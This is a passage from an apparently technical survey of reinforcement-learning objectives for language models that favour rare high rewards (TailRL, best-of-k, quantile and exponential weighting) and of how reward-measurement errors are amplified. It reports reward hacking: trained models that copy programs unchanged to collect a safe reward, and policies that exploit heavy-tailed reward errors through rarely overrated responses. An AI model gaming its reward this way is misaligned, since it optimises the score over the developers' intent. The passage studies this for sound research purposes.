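where p(τ) is again the tail probability. In the family of objectives described earlier, this means φ(p) = log p and therefore φ′(p) = 1/p. A threshold that one rollout in a thousand exceeds has a weight of 1,000, and a threshold that every rollout exceeds has a weight of 1. With pass/fail rewards all thresholds have the same probability, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues explain the TailRL objective as a quality audit. The auditor spaces several thresholds evenly over the reward range and draws a new response for each. The policy passes if every response exceeds its threshold. The objective is the log-probability of passing divided by the number of thresholds, in the limit of many thresholds.

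The earlier policy earns rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. It exceeds thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product, 0.0025, is the probability that the policy passes. The natural logarithm of 0.0025, divided by five, is −1.198, which is also the exact value of the integral for this policy.

Moving one percentage point of probability from a reward of 0.6 to 1.0 raises the TailRL objective by 0.4 × ln(0.11/0.10) = 0.038. Moving one point from 0.2 to 0.6 raises it by 0.4 × ln(0.51/0.50) = 0.008. Both changes raise the mean reward equally, but the second barely affects best-of-8. TailRL therefore gives more weight to improvements at rare high rewards while still giving some weight to improvements at more common levels.

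In the imitation view of Song and colleagues, a TailRL update moves the policy towards the responses one would get by picking a threshold at random and sampling only among responses that exceed it. For this policy, the target consists of 10% responses with reward 0.2, 40% with 0.6 and 50% with 1.0. An expected-reward update instead weights each response by its probability times its reward, which gives 23%, 55% and 23% respectively.

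### A sum over every best-of-k

TailRL needs no deployment budget because its gradient already contains the gradient of best-of-k for every k. For any probability p above zero, the geometric series gives

1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = Σ (1 − p)^(k−1).

The weight that best-of-k gives a threshold is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so each term of the series is that weight divided by k. Applying this at every threshold and integrating gives

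∇J = Σ (1/k) ∇best-of-k, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on without end.

The harmonic coefficients (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) come from the logarithm, so they don't need tuning. TailRL suits developers who don't know how many responses users will draw, or who expect the number to vary between users. If a developer knows that users will draw exactly eight, best-of-8 is the better objective because it gives the exact gradient for that case.

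### Sharing credit among the rollouts

To estimate this gradient from a group, the program gives each threshold one unit of credit per unit of reward and divides the credit equally among the rollouts that exceed the threshold. If n(τ) rollouts earn more than τ, rollout i receives a total of

ωᵢ = ∫₀^(Rᵢ) dτ / n(τ).

In the example group, with six rewards of 0, one of 1 and one of 10, the calculation has four steps:

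1. Two rollouts exceed the thresholds from 0 to 1, so each receives half of that unit, or 0.5.
2. Only the rollout with reward 10 exceeds the thresholds from 1 to 10, so it receives all nine units.
3. The weights are therefore 9.5 for the 10, 0.5 for the 1 and 0 for each of the others. They add up to 10, the highest reward in the group, as TailRL's weights always do.
4. Subtracting the average weight, 10/8 = 1.25, gives advantages of 8.25, −0.75 and −1.25.

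A program can compute the weights without an integral by sorting the rewards from lowest to highest and starting with a weight of 0. At each step up to the next reward, it adds the gap between the two rewards divided by the number of rollouts at or above the higher one.

These advantages resemble the 8.625, −0.375 and −1.375 of mean-centred GRPO, but TailRL sums over the group, whereas GRPO averages. In a program that averages, the TailRL advantages must be multiplied by eight, which gives 66, −6 and −10. The response with reward 10 then has nearly eight times the influence it has under mean-centred GRPO. If all eight rollouts had exceeded the same thresholds, the credit per rollout would have been the same under both methods.

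TailRL can also lower the probability of the second-best response, and does so more readily than mean-centred GRPO. When the other six rewards are 0, the second-best response's advantage turns negative under TailRL once the highest reward is more than four times its own, compared with seven times under mean-centred GRPO. The limit is lower for TailRL because the second-best response shares its credit with the best one.

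The estimator is unbiased for the same reason as MaxRL. At a single threshold, dividing the credit among the rollouts that exceed it is the same as averaging over c successes. Its expected value is therefore the truncated gradient, with a weight of

φ′(p) = [1 − (1 − p)^G] / p.

Integrating over thresholds gives the sum of (1/k) ∇best-of-k up to k = G. The weights sum to the group's highest reward, so subtracting their average from each weight subtracts 1/G times an estimate of the best-of-G gradient. This removes the last term, and the sum ends at k = G − 1.

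### Why a small group optimises a weaker objective

In expected-reward training, more rollouts reduce gradient noise without changing the objective. In TailRL, the group size also determines the objective. After centring, a group of eight covers only best-of-1 to best-of-7, so no threshold can have a weight above 7, however rarely the policy exceeds it.

The truncation hardly matters for common rewards. A threshold that half of the rollouts exceed has a weight of 1.98 in a group of eight, compared with 2 in an unlimited group. But for a threshold that only 0.1% exceed, the weight is 6.98 instead of 1,000. With small groups, the method therefore favours rare rewards only moderately. With groups of two, TailRL's update differs from that of mean-centred GRPO only in scale.

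TailRL also infers nothing about thresholds above the highest reward in the group, whereas TEA would extrapolate to them. No rollout exceeds these thresholds, so TailRL assigns no credit for them until the policy samples a better response.

### Boxes, mazes and screenshots

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on four tasks. The box-drawing task tests the theory most cleanly. The model chooses among 6.25 million possible boxes, and a program can compute the probability and reward of each, so they could maximise the exact TailRL objective and compare it with the estimate from a finite group.

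As the number of rollouts per image grew from 16 to 1,024, TailRL's results moved steadily closer to those of the exact objective. GRPO improved only slightly with more rollouts, and RLOO did not improve at all. TailRL with 16 rollouts beat both methods with 1,024 on the share of boxes with an overlap above 0.5, on mean overlap and on best-of-1,024. Its lead was largest on difficult images, where the object was very small or nearly filled the frame. With 1,024 rollouts, TailRL reached a mean overlap of 0.49 on these images, compared with about 0.30 for GRPO and RLOO.

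PKPO came closer, matching TailRL on best-of-1,024 at equal training compute, but its mean overlap was much lower. This is consistent with best-of-k giving tiny weights to common rewards when k is large.

The maze experiment varied how rare success was at the start. A 3-million-parameter model earned partial credit for ending near the goal and a reward of 1 only for a shortest path. Ramasubramanian and colleagues stopped its supervised pretraining at seven points, producing models that found a shortest path in 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts. They then trained each model on 256 mazes per step, with 16 rollouts per maze.

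When training started from the lowest success rates, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably, while TailRL learned. PKPO improved pass@1 from every starting point but stayed below TailRL. When training started from the higher success rates, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO ended with similar pass@1, though TailRL still gained more from repeated sampling.

From a starting rate of 0.024%, TailRL barely learned with groups of 4, improved sharply with groups of 16, and improved only a little more with 64 and 256. Groups of 4 initially produce a shortest path about once in four steps, while groups of 16 produce about one per step. Going from 4 to 16 also raises TailRL's maximum weight from 3 to 15, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of the stronger objective. But more data alone was not enough, because GRPO stayed near its starting level at all four group sizes and RLOO found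 no shortest paths.

The third task was to click on the right place in a screenshot, given an instruction. The models were Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward combined distance from the target, a bonus for hitting it and a bonus for a readable answer. Only this experiment, of the four, used groups of 8 rollouts.

TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1 on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, but RLOO soon stopped improving with more samples. TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 samples on the smaller model and 4 on the larger one, or 128 and 256 times fewer. These ratios make the gains look much larger than they are, partly because RLOO's curve is so flat. At 128 samples, TailRL beat the better of GRPO and RLOO in eleven of twelve combinations of model and software category, by at most 12 percentage points. Chance could account for some of these gains because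 they come from a single training run per method.

### Faster programs and the temptation to copy

In the program-speedup task, a correct rewrite of a slow C++ program receives a reward equal to its speedup, and a failed rewrite receives 0. A model can always get a reward of exactly 1 by returning the program unchanged. A processor simulator measured the running times, so timing noise could not create false speedups.

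Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for one pass over the programs, about 300 steps, with groups of 16 and three runs per method. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon converged to copying. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their mean reward stayed just below 1. TailRL's mean reward rose to 2.92 and was still increasing when training ended. On 878 test problems, the average best-of-1,024 speedup was 7.7× for TailRL, 0.98× for GRPO and 0.96× for RLOO. The untrained model did better than GRPO and RLOO here too, and its speedup approached 2× as the number of samples grew.

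TailRL could avoid the trap because of how it weights reward thresholds. At the start, about 26% of rewrites were correct and 2% were faster than the original. In groups of 16, TailRL gives thresholds just below 1 a weight of about 3.9 and those just above 1 a weight of about 13. If the policy then learns to copy until 98% of its programs are correct and only 1% are faster, the weight below 1 falls to 1.02 and the weight above 1 rises to 14. Copying therefore receives a shrinking share of the credit, while rare improvements are still weighted heavily. Under expected reward, both weights stay at 1.

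GRPO and RLOO are meant to increase expected reward, but they ended with a lower mean reward than TailRL. Copying was therefore not the best policy even for a user who draws only one response. GRPO and RLOO failed because they explored too little. Once almost every rollout was a copy, the groups contained too few better programs to learn from. A bonus for varied output might also have prevented this, but the experiment did not include one.

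In one published example, the program to be sped up computes the edit distance between two strings. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO returned it unchanged. The best of 64 TailRL rewrites ran 27 times faster, and the untrained model's best ran 5 times faster. TailRL's version keeps the original algorithm but replaces the C++ input and output streams with C functions and no longer fills a large table with zeros before starting. The speedup is legitimate, but a high reward in this task doesn't require a better algorithm.

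TailRL's exploration lowers its share of correct programs below the 98% that GRPO and RLOO reach. Users with a test suite can discard the failures, but for others, programs that are three times faster on average but sometimes wrong may be useless. The reward determines this tradeoff, since a failure earns only one unit less than a copy, while a tenfold speedup earns nine more.

### Reward scale and the fairness of the comparisons

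TailRL has no setting for the budget, but it depends on how the developer measures the reward. Adding a constant to the reward or changing its units doesn't alter the direction of a prompt's update, but stretching one part of the scale does. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others is equivalent to applying TailRL to a transformed reward, so the choice of scale determines which improvements count most.

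In the example group, replacing each reward r by log₂(1 + r) turns the 10 into 3.46 and leaves the 1 and the 0s unchanged. The centred advantages become 2.53, 0.07 and −0.43. The second-best response now gets a positive advantage, although the order of the responses is the same. Expected reward and best-of-k also depend on the reward scale, so this dependence is no reason to prefer them to TailRL. But although TailRL has no tuning parameter, its users still have to choose a reward scale.

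The scale also affects the balance between prompts. As in mean-centred GRPO, no divisor limits the update from a prompt with very high rewards.

The competing methods may not have been at their best. In the language-model experiments, Ramasubramanian and colleagues gave all methods the same learning rate and training schedule and changed only the advantages. This isolates the effect of the advantage formula, but one learning rate may not suit advantages of different sizes. A lower learning rate, which recovered most of GRPO's lost pass@256 in the F-GRPO experiments, might also have slowed the collapse into copying. Update size probably doesn't explain all the differences, though, because in the box-drawing experiments TailRL beat both GRPO, which had the largest gradients, and RLOO, which had the smallest.

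The runs also used no KL penalty, which in other settings keeps a policy close to the initial model, whose outputs are varied. The box and maze experiments included PKPO, but the screenshot and programming experiments compared TailRL only with GRPO and RLOO. It is therefore unclear how much of TailRL's gain a best-of-k method such as PKPO would have achieved on those last two tasks, which are the closest to ordinary language-model training. The largest model in the TailRL experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the one that learned to speed up programs had 1.7 billion. A stronger model would probably find fast rewrites more often from the start, which might reduce TailRL's advantage, since its lead in pass@1 in the maze experiment shrank as initial success became more common.

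## Quantile cut-offs and exponential weighting of rewards

TailRL gives more weight to a reward threshold the more rarely the policy exceeds it. Older objectives from the theory of risk have a similar aim. They emphasize either the worst outcomes of a gamble (risk-averse) or the best (risk-seeking), because an investor may care more about these than about the average. One risk-seeking objective ignores every reward below a high quantile, and another weights rewards exponentially.

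### Training on the top share of rewards

In symbolic regression, a program searches for a formula that fits a set of data points. Petersen, Landajuela and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a neural network to write candidate formulas and rewarded it for a good fit. Since the user needs only one good formula, they maximised the average reward of the best share α of samples,

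J = E[R | R ≥ q],

where q is the (1 − α) quantile of the reward distribution. For a continuous distribution, this equals the quantile plus the average excess over it:

J = q + (1/α) E[max(R − q, 0)].

The quantile moves as the policy changes, but this has no effect on the gradient. If q rises by a small amount, the first term rises by the same amount. The excess of each reward above q shrinks by that amount too, and such rewards have probability α, so after the division by α the two changes cancel. This leaves

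∇J = (1/α) E[max(R − q, 0) ∇log π(y)].

A response whose reward is above the quantile q gets an advantage proportional to how far its reward exceeds q, and every other response gets zero. On the tail-probability curve, a reward threshold has a weight of 1/α if the share of responses exceeding it is less than α, and zero otherwise. With α = 5%, the nonzero weight is 20. Petersen and colleagues recovered the correct formula 83.6% of the time with this objective and 46.7% with the ordinary policy gradient.

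The program has to estimate q from the sampled rewards. With 1,000 samples and α = 5%, about 50 lie above the true quantile, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. With eight rollouts and α = 25%, exactly two lie above it in only 31% of groups, and in 10% of groups none do. At α = 5%, no rollout lies above it in 66% of groups, but the program still treats the best of the eight as a top response.

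The result can also depend on how the software defines a quantile. In the example group, with six rewards of 0, one of 1 and one of 10, the 75% quantile lies between 0 and 1. If the software uses 0, the two best responses exceed the cut-off by 10 and 1. If it uses 1, they exceed it by 9 and 0, so the second-best response no longer contributes to the update. TEA is sensitive to this choice too, because it fits its curve above the same kind of quantile.

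A cut-off can also remove the learning signal. If all rewards in the top share are equal, each equals the quantile, and the difference between them is zero. With pass/fail rewards, this happens on any prompt with a success rate above α. Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients*, describe "tail barriers" that can reduce the gradient to zero, and avoid them by weighting formulas by rank.

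### Weighting rewards exponentially

Exponential weighting needs no cut-off. The objective, often called entropic, is

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where β is a positive constant. For small β, as *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, it is approximately

J ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R].

The objective therefore tends to the mean as β approaches 0, and a small positive β adds a bonus for variance.

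For large β, let R_max be the highest possible reward and p the probability that the policy earns it. The average of exp(βR) is at least p exp(βR_max) and at most exp(βR_max). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

R_max + (log p)/β ≤ J ≤ R_max.

The left side approaches R_max as β grows, so J does too. For the earlier policy with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and a mean of 0.44, J is 0.52 at β = 2, 0.78 at β = 10 and 0.98 at β = 100.

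Differentiating the logarithm gives

∇J = (1/β) E[w(y) ∇log π(y)], where w(y) = exp(βR(y)) / E[exp(βR)].

Each response has a weight w, equal to exp(βR) divided by the expected value of exp(βR). The weights average 1, so subtracting 1 as a baseline and dividing by β gives the advantage (w − 1)/β. In practice, the group's average of exp(βR) replaces the expected value.

That average can be very inaccurate. Suppose a policy earns 10 on 1% of rollouts and 0 otherwise. At β = 2, the true average of exp(βR) is about 4.9 million, but 92% of groups of eight contain no 10 and give an estimate of 1. The choice of β also depends on the unit of reward. In the example group, β = 2 puts practically all the weight on the response with reward 10, but dividing every reward by a thousand would make the eight weights nearly equal. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) reports that existing policy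 gradients for this objective are noisy and numerically unstable. Its method is more stable but still requires tuning β for each task.

### Risk-sensitive GRPO for pass@k

Pass/fail rewards always have the same scale, which makes a fixed β more practical. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used one in RS-GRPO, a version of GRPO that changes only the advantages. If c of G responses succeed, a success's advantage exceeds a failure's by

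(1/β)(e^β − 1) / [1 + (c/G)(e^β − 1)].

In mean-centred GRPO this gap is always 1. The table gives it for a group of eight.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean-centred GRPO | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

At β = 2, RS-GRPO strengthens updates on hard prompts and weakens them on easy ones. At β = 8, a lone success gets no more weight than in mean-centred GRPO, and the method only weakens the other updates. For very large β, the advantages approach those of MaxRL divided by β.

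Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The policy started concentrated around an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action earned 1. It stayed near the inferior action when β was below 4 and found the best one when β was 4 or more. They also prove that a single ordinary gradient step can lower the best action's probability, whereas the exponential objective raises it if β is large enough. Beyond some point, a larger β slows progress. The proofs concern the exact gradient, which includes every action, even those a group hasn't sampled.

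The main experiments used mathematics problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 on six benchmarks and includes the competing pass@k method with the highest pass@32.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Best competing pass@k method | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4% / 37.5% | 20.4% / 42.3% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6% / 45.3% | 26.2% / 51.0% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
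| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5% / 40.0% | 24.4% / 45.8% | 26.4% / 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7% / 41.8% | – | 24.8% / 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 27.7% / 48.1% | – | 30.3% / 53.1% |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points over GRPO and kept or improved pass@1. The best competing method had a slightly higher pass@32 in all three comparisons but a lower pass@1. PKPO, tested on the smallest model, did worse than GRPO on both measures. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to PKPO's lack of negative advantages.

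On three of the five models, GRPO did worse than the untrained model with more than 256 samples, while RS-GRPO did better. On the other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, RS-GRPO also failed to beat the untrained model at large sample counts. A larger β helped the model solve more of the training problems at least once, but slowed the growth of the average reward. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2.

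Smaller updates may account for part of the gain, as they did in the F-GRPO experiments. At β = 2, RS-GRPO's update is smaller than mean-centred GRPO's whenever more than about a third of the group succeeds. Jiang and colleagues used the same settings for every method, so their results can't separate the effect of smaller updates from the benefit of favouring hard prompts.

### Training on one problem to find one solution

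TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, January 2026) uses exponential weighting to train a language model on a single open problem, such as writing the fastest possible program for a given calculation. The researchers keep the best solution found during training and don't use the model afterwards, so only the maximum reward matters.

Each run uses the model gpt-oss-120b, takes 50 steps and costs about $500. At every step the model writes 512 solutions, in 8 groups of 64. All responses in a group start from the same earlier solution, which the program picks from an archive. The program favours solutions that have already led to a high reward, and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried to improve.

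Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no fixed β worked well across tasks. A large β made training unstable at first, and a small one made the advantages vanish later, when improvements had become tiny. They therefore choose β separately for each group. If rollout i has the share

qᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σ exp(βRⱼ)

of the group's total weight, the program searches for the β at which the shares' KL divergence from a uniform distribution is ln 2:

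Σ qᵢ log(G qᵢ) = ln 2.

If half the group shared all the weight equally, the divergence would be exactly ln 2. The rule therefore fixes how concentrated the weights are, whatever the scale of the rewards. The advantage then compares each response with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / [average of exp(βRⱼ) over the other rollouts] − 1.

(The program subtracts the group's highest reward inside every exponent to avoid huge numbers, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

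In the example group, the rule sets β to 0.250. The second row of the table replaces the 10 with 100.

| Highest reward | β | Share of the highest | Share of the 1 | Share of each 0 | Advantage of the highest | Advantage of the 1 | Advantage of each 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.250 | 62.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 10.7 | −0.51 | −0.62 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 62.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 10.8 | −0.60 | −0.61 |

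The tenfold increase in the highest reward barely changes that response's share of the weight because β falls to a tenth of its former value. For a fixed divergence, one response's share is largest when all the others are equal, so it cannot exceed 62.7% in a group of eight or about 31% in a group of 64. The rule caps an outlier's influence, much as the √(G − 1) limit does in standardised GRPO, but it also gives the response with reward 1 nearly the same weight as the failures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues intend the cap to keep a few outliers from dominating an update.

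Like standardisation, the rule magnifies small differences in reward. This is useful late in a search, when real improvements are small, but it magnifies measurement noise just as much. The rule also fails when more than half the group ties for the highest reward, because no β can then concentrate the weights enough. TTT-Discover is therefore limited to continuous rewards.

The next table compares its results with earlier records and with the best of 25,600 independent responses from the untrained model, which is the same number of samples.

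| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
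| TriMul matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39, score | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

TTT-Discover set records on four of these five problems. On a second chip-programming task, its programs were no faster than the best human entry. On a biology task, removing noise from single-cell data, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 for an evolutionary search that used the same model without training it.

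An ablation on the TriMul task separates the objective from the reuse of earlier solutions. (Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed these programs with their own setup instead of the competition's.)

| Training objective | Starting point of each attempt | Fastest program, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Archive | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | Archive | 1,484 |
| Expected reward | Archive | 1,986 |
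| No training | Archive | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Expected reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

With the archive, training on expected reward barely improved on no training, while the adaptive exponential objective cut the runtime by 42%. Without the archive, the objective made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the two components work together, but it comes from a single problem and one run per setting. The value β = 2 came from Jiang and colleagues' work on pass/fail rewards and may not suit this reward scale. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could improve the weaker versions. The ablation didn't include a best-of-k estimator, so it doesn't show that exponential weighting is the best way to favour the maximum.

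### Stressing the lower tail instead

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, October 2025) emphasizes the lower tail. It uses pass/fail rewards, which have too few values for quantiles to be useful, so it bundles one response to each of five questions and adds up their rewards for a score from 0 to 5. All responses in a bundle share one advantage.

RiskPO gives extra weight to bundle scores below the 20% quantile and ordinary weight to those between the 20% and 80% quantiles, and it ignores differences between scores above the 80% quantile. Suppose the two quantiles are 1 and 4, and scores in the lower tail count double. Bundles with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then get advantages of −5, −3, −2 and −1, and those with 4 or 5 get zero. RiskPO maintains a running estimate of each quantile and adjusts it slightly at each step, to avoid estimating the quantiles from one small batch.

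Ren and colleagues expect this to help exploration because of its effect on entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over responses. For a small step of a simple policy with learning rate η,

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(y), A(y)).

Entropy falls when responses that are already likely also get higher advantages. Ren and colleagues assume that responses become more probable as reward rises within the upper tail and as reward falls within the lower tail. Measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this assumption. If it holds, training that emphasizes the lower tail makes likely mistakes less probable without further reinforcing likely successes, so entropy falls more slowly than under expected-reward training.

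On six mathematics benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 46.7% pass@1, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO. When Ren and colleagues reversed the objective to emphasize the upper tail, entropy fell sharply. The reversed objective had higher accuracy on MATH than RiskPO for the first 50 steps, but then rose only from 52% to 54%, while RiskPO rose from 52% to 56%. Bundling also raised average accuracy on two easier benchmarks, from 65.8% without bundles to 68.3% with bundles of five.

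RiskPO and RS-GRPO both shift training towards hard questions, so their results conflict less directly than their names suggest. RiskPO's scores combine different questions, so the lower tail contains mostly hard ones. RS-GRPO compares responses to the same question and gives more weight to rare successes on hard questions. The entropy argument also depends on high-reward responses already being likely. Reinforcing a rare success spreads probability more evenly, at least at first, and Jiang and colleagues did find more distinct answers after RS-GRPO than after GRPO.

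### Exploration bonuses for exponential training

Later tests of TTT-Discover did find a loss of variety. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, grouped its correct solutions by algorithm family and measured the entropy across families. On four mathematical problems, the entropy had fallen to an average of 0.65 bits by epoch 5, compared with about 1.42 bits for their own method, UG-TTT. They blame the expected-reward objective, but their TTT-Discover baseline uses exponential weighting, which evidently did not prevent the collapse.

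UG-TTT trains five small sets of additional parameters, called adapters, on top of the same model. Where the adapters disagree about the next token, the model has probably not learned enough, so UG-TTT adds a bonus to responses with strong disagreement. Another loss term keeps the adapters from becoming identical. The method raised the highest reward on three of the four problems. The runs used an 8-billion-parameter model with groups of 8 and 64 rollouts per epoch, compared with 512 per step in the original TTT-Discover experiments.

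Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CURIO* that strong exponential weighting can suppress an approach that has a low reward now but may become the best one after several refinements, before the model has tried them. To counter this, they add a curiosity bonus. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state changes with each token, and its prediction error determines the bonus. Only tokens outside the model's top choices are eligible, and the bonus shrinks as training proceeds.

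CURIO and its control, a matched run without the curiosity bonus, both used TTT-Discover's exponential weights. Averaged over three runs, the bonus improved results on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best known result on the sixth. It also improved the denoising score at every model size from 8 to 235 billion parameters. The largest relative gains were 18.3% on a matrix problem and 10.8% on denoising. The programs were also more varied, although Feng and colleagues caution that differences in code do not prove differences in ideas. Because both runs used the same weights, the experiment does not show that the weighting caused the loss of variety. That could be tested by varying β while keeping the archive and the number of rollouts fixed.

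## When the highest measured rewards are wrong

Best-of-k estimators, TEA, TailRL and exponential weighting all assume that a higher measured reward means a better response. Suppose the 10 in the example group is a mistake and its response deserves a 0. The response with reward 1 is then the best of the eight, but MaxPO, TailRL and both forms of GRPO make it less likely. Centring on the median would stop the update from penalising that response, but would still reinforce the wrongly scored response most strongly.

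### How selection favours errors

Let a measured reward be R = V + X, where V is the response's true quality and X is an error. If both are Gaussian with mean 0, independent, and have standard deviations s and e, the expected quality of a response with measured reward R is

E[V | R] = R s²/(s² + e²).

The rest of R is error. The same fraction applies to the highest of k measured rewards. The expected value of that highest reward is √(s² + e²) times the expected maximum of k standard Gaussian draws. In the table, s is 1.

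| Standard deviation of the error | Best of 8, measured | Best of 8, true | Best of 128, measured | Best of 128, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 2.90 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 3.67 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 5.80 | 1.16 |

Larger errors in the measured reward raise the highest score but lower the true quality of the sample that receives it. Drawing more samples still improves the quality of the top-scoring sample, though its score rises faster.

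Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in a related setting. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the 16-question runs, the best rewrite's lead over the average rewrite was only 1–51% as large on fresh questions as on the questions used to select it.

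Random errors that average zero for every response make the ordinary policy gradient noisier but don't change its average direction, because expected rewards stay the same. In best-of-k training, however, the same errors can favor responses whose scores are less reliable. Suppose that every type A response has a quality of 1 and always scores 1, while every type B response has a quality of 0 and a normally distributed score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected highest score among eight responses is 1 for a policy that writes only A and about 2.85 for one that writes only B, so best-of-8 training would prefer B even though every B response is worse.

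### Errors with a heavier tail than quality

Gaussian errors are a mild case, since very large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that quality is a standard Gaussian, and that a grader measures it exactly 99% of the time and otherwise returns a huge random number unrelated to the response. If any of n responses gets such a number, the highest-scoring response is a random one, with an average quality of 0. The expected quality of the highest-scoring response is therefore 0.99^n times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard Gaussian. It rises from 1.31 for 8 responses to 1.50 for 32, then falls to 0.72 for 128 and 0.02 for 512, while the highest score keeps rising.

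*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about the expected quality of responses whose measured reward exceeds a threshold t, as t grows. Suppose the error in the measured reward is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of these responses approaches the average over all responses. If the error's tail is light enough, as a Gaussian's is, and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality grows without limit.

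A policy can exploit errors in the reward despite GRPO's KL penalty. When measured rewards have a heavy tail, the policy can raise its average score without limit by producing extremely overrated responses very rarely, and such a small change in probabilities incurs almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but this doesn't mean that training will find them. Such policies can't exist if the reward is bounded.

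The measurements by Kwa and colleagues are fairly reassuring about the reward models of the time. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately Gaussian. But this evidence is indirect. It concerns the scores rather than the errors, and samples from an untrained policy may not include the mistakes a trained policy would learn to exploit. Kwa and colleagues also note that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

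### Ranking the best responses correctly

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examines which reward errors do the most damage. It starts from the policy that maximises measured reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀. This policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

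They assumed that both true and measured rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the initial policy, and that responses with the same true reward get the same measured reward. Let g(u) be the true reward of responses whose measured reward is u. The expected true reward after training is then

∫₀¹ g(u) exp(u/β) du / [β (exp(1/β) − 1)].

The KL divergence doesn't depend on g, so the formula compares patterns of error at the same distance from the initial policy. The exponential puts most of the weight on responses with the highest measured rewards. The table shows the formula's results for a correct ranking and for two rankings that reverse the order of half the responses.

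| Measured ranking | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Better half reversed | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Errors in the worse half of responses hardly matter, but errors in the better half lead to over-optimisation, where true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high rewards, and that a reward that ranks only the best responses correctly can be enough for training.

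The theorem assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores, so it does not cover random errors. The weight in the formula depends on measured reward, so mistakenly giving a poor response a top score is at least as harmful as ranking two excellent ones in the wrong order, and a reward model has to avoid both errors.

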